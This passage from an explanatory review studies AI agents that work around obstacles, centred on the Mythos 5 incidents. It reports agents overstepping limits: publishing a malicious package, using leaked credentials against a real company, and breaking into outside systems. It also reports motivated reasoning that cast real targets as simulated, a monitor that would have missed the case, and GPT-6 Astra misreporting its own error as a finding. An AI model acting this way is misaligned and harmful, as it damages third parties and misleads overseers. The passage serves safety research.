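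Anthropic examined a similar incident in its September 2026 assessment of four earlier cases. Mythos 5 was again attempting a capture-the-flag exercise. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It set out to publish a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an account to publish, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the address, so it looked for money to pay for a number. It found none, but it got an email address another way, opened the account and published the package, which fifteen systems installed.

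The model reasoned in the same pattern as Newell and Simon's parent with the broken-down car. Each step made sense only as a condition for the next, and when the model could not get the phone number, it replaced that step and kept the rest of the plan. It received no message identifying the missing item and the remedy. This is stronger evidence than anything in the DEPS or Voyager logs that a language-model agent can search for means on its own, although it is one run and the model's training data will have included text about hacking.

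### Replaying the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's worst run to find out what would have made the model stop. When the agent's history grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added statements to it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced the results of the model's actions.

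The investigators added between 0 and 16 statements stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the internet was real. They ran each version 25 times. Even with all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. They also questioned the model separately. Once they had added about four statements, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

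They then added a section telling the agent not to attack, but it continued in three of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition usually stopped the agent, while the facts that made the prohibition necessary never had. With so few runs, the true rate of disobedience could be from about 3% to 31%.

These results could mean that the model reasoned well about means and gave almost no weight to the harm, or that it persisted without considering whether its plan would still work. The added statements made the plan less likely to work. If the maintainer has nothing to do with the exercise, compromising the project brings the model closer to the flag only if some machine inside the exercise happens to use the software. An agent that followed this through might have dropped the plan as useless, even if it ignored the harm. On the second reading, the model's persistence looks more like that of an animal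 pressing a lever that no longer delivers anything. The replays can't distinguish between the two readings because they never tested a real maintainer with a clearly useful attack, or a simulated maintainer with a clearly useless one.

Other models behaved differently in Anthropic's replays of its own incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model had stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real. When Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so a single apparently well-judged stop can be luck, as can a single recovery.

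As tests of how an agent's record affects its behaviour, the AISI replays come close to the design that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend, because the investigators changed only the text the model read. However, the replays did not restore the original environment, so the simulator had to invent plausible results. The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the analysis because it too often recognised the simulation.

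### What the investigators concluded about causes

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real and compiled 15 kinds of bad argument from models' answers. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers have such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must be solvable, so the person on the only open route must be part of it. A few times it cited messages it had posted itself.

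All of these errors favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Weaker Anthropic models made fewer of them, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The investigators call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suggest that training may have favoured models whose conclusions depend partly on whether acting on them gets the task done. They had no access to the training process and say their evidence for this is indirect.

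Their hypothesis resembles the problem with rewarding reflections in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, where a false explanation earns full reward if the next attempt succeeds. Anthropic could examine its own training data, and its findings only partly fit the hypothesis. It saw biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but one would expect such reasoning to become more common during training if reward directly reinforced it, and it did not. More training environments aimed at alignment reduced the biased reasoning. Anthropic identified no single root cause.

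The scaffold played some part in AISI's incident. Mythos 5's original summary described real people as "personas", so the model read an early mistake as established fact each time it returned to its notes. A wrong lesson in a Reflexion agent's memory can mislead it in the same way. The summary's wording can't be the whole explanation, because the investigators removed such wording before the replays and the model attacked anyway.

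In July, Anthropic relied on Claude's own account to report that it seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 read the same tool results one at a time, they were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. So the model could recognize the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task changed how it interpreted that evidence.

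### Why models stop

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which the model starts from a summary of its failed attempts and an outsider offers a tempting way forward. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason models stated in their reasoning for not trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
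|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the attack was off limits, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it wouldn't work. A model that holds back because it expects the attack to fail may go further once it becomes better at getting past obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The 8% for Opus 4.8 is probably too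 low, since most of its runs ended early when it reached its limit on text.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better, and that Anthropic and AISI explain this differently. Anthropic hypothesises that better training reduced the biased reasoning. AISI does not confidently credit training, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

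Agents also need a way to stop. In the earliest of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. If a scaffold accepts only a flag, an agent that correctly concludes there is no permitted way forward can only carry on.

### Settling for a first attempt

The hacking runs went on for many hours, through one blocked route after another. Current models have the opposite fault in research work. Epoch AI, a research group, has been giving models tasks from its own staff's work and grading them as it would an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six leading models met the standard. On the research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas, and preferred their own output to better work by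 people.

A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had reported that the two leading models of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. They also described a misdiagnosis by GPT-6 Astra. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set too low a limit on the text they had to work with, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported this as a key finding about what those models could do. The cause was its own limit, and it could have checked this by raising the limit and rerunning the experiment.

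These models may be inventive in one setting and accept mediocre work in another because the settings differ in how clearly they show success. A missing flag shows that the model hasn't succeeded yet. A mediocre research plan produces no error message, so unless the model judges its own work harshly, it has no failure to respond to. AutoGPT had the same problem in Minecraft, where it had no critic. The newest models do well in the ARC-AGI-3 games, which show clearly whether a level is finished. The flexibility therefore seems real, but it depends a good deal on the environment signalling failure.

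This explanation is a guess. Research tasks differ from games and hacking exercises in other ways, and a human grader's standards may be hard to learn. Researchers could test the explanation by telling a model that its first plan was inadequate, without saying why, and comparing its second plan with one that another copy of the model wrote from scratch.

### Which cases get reported

Almost everything known about workarounds comes from cases that someone noticed and chose to publish. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team found the July incident because unusual data transfers were leaving AISI's systems. An agent that stops at a login page and reports that it can't get in will not trigger an alarm or a news story.

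The measured rate of such incidents depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no incident as severe as the four it already knew about, which comprised seven runs, or about one in 69 million. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The first rate includes vast numbers of transcripts in which the agent had no internet access or nothing blocked it. The second comes from an insoluble task with the safeguards off, and it also counts milder actions. A more useful figure would be how often an agent that meets a restriction in ordinary work goes around it, which neither rate measures.

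*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety document for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that routine monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This percentage is again based on all completions, including those in which the model never met a restriction. If the model met a restriction in one completion in a thousand, it could have circumvented restrictions in nearly a tenth of those cases.

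Uneventful results are sometimes published. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for sabotage by four models and confirmed none, though the models often refused tasks. The selection of cases can also understate how often incidents happen, as well as exaggerate it. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. If an agent works around an obstacle without mentioning it and gets the user the right data, nobody may recognize it as an incident.

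### From a workaround to a risk

These cases bear on the objection from habit. A model that looks for money to get a phone number, which it needs to get an email address, is not repeating a rewarded movement. Whether it is acquiring resources in the sense of the instrumental convergence argument is a separate question. Mythos 5 sought the money for one purchase during one exercise, and seeking what the current task requires is different from gathering power because power is useful for nearly everything.

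Anthropic reports no sign in its incidents of goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. In a risk report, it writes that it doesn't believe Mythos Preview has dangerous coherent goals, although it had seen the model's willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. Mythos 5 certainly wanted the flag by Soares's behavioural definition, but a line of text stopped the attack in 22 of 25 replays. This is consistent with the critics' reply that people can change such wants through the prompt.

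Runs with a single task are poor evidence of a lasting goal, however, because the goal and the task would lead to the same behavior until the task ends. A better test would be to cancel the exercise halfway through, give the agent other work, and see whether it went back to pursuing the flag. Anthropic has published simulated deployments that are closer to such a test, in which models acted on motives of their own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. Those failures are different in kind from workarounds, and counting workarounds gives little indication of how common they are.

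The distinction may not matter much to the people affected. Fifteen systems installed the package whether or not the model had any ambitions, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a real company's database. Russell's cancer-curing system is dangerous for the same reason, which is that it searches capably for means to an assigned goal and gives too little weight to everything else. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything and the safeguards are on. It tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, and those that block actions as they happen did well. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated.
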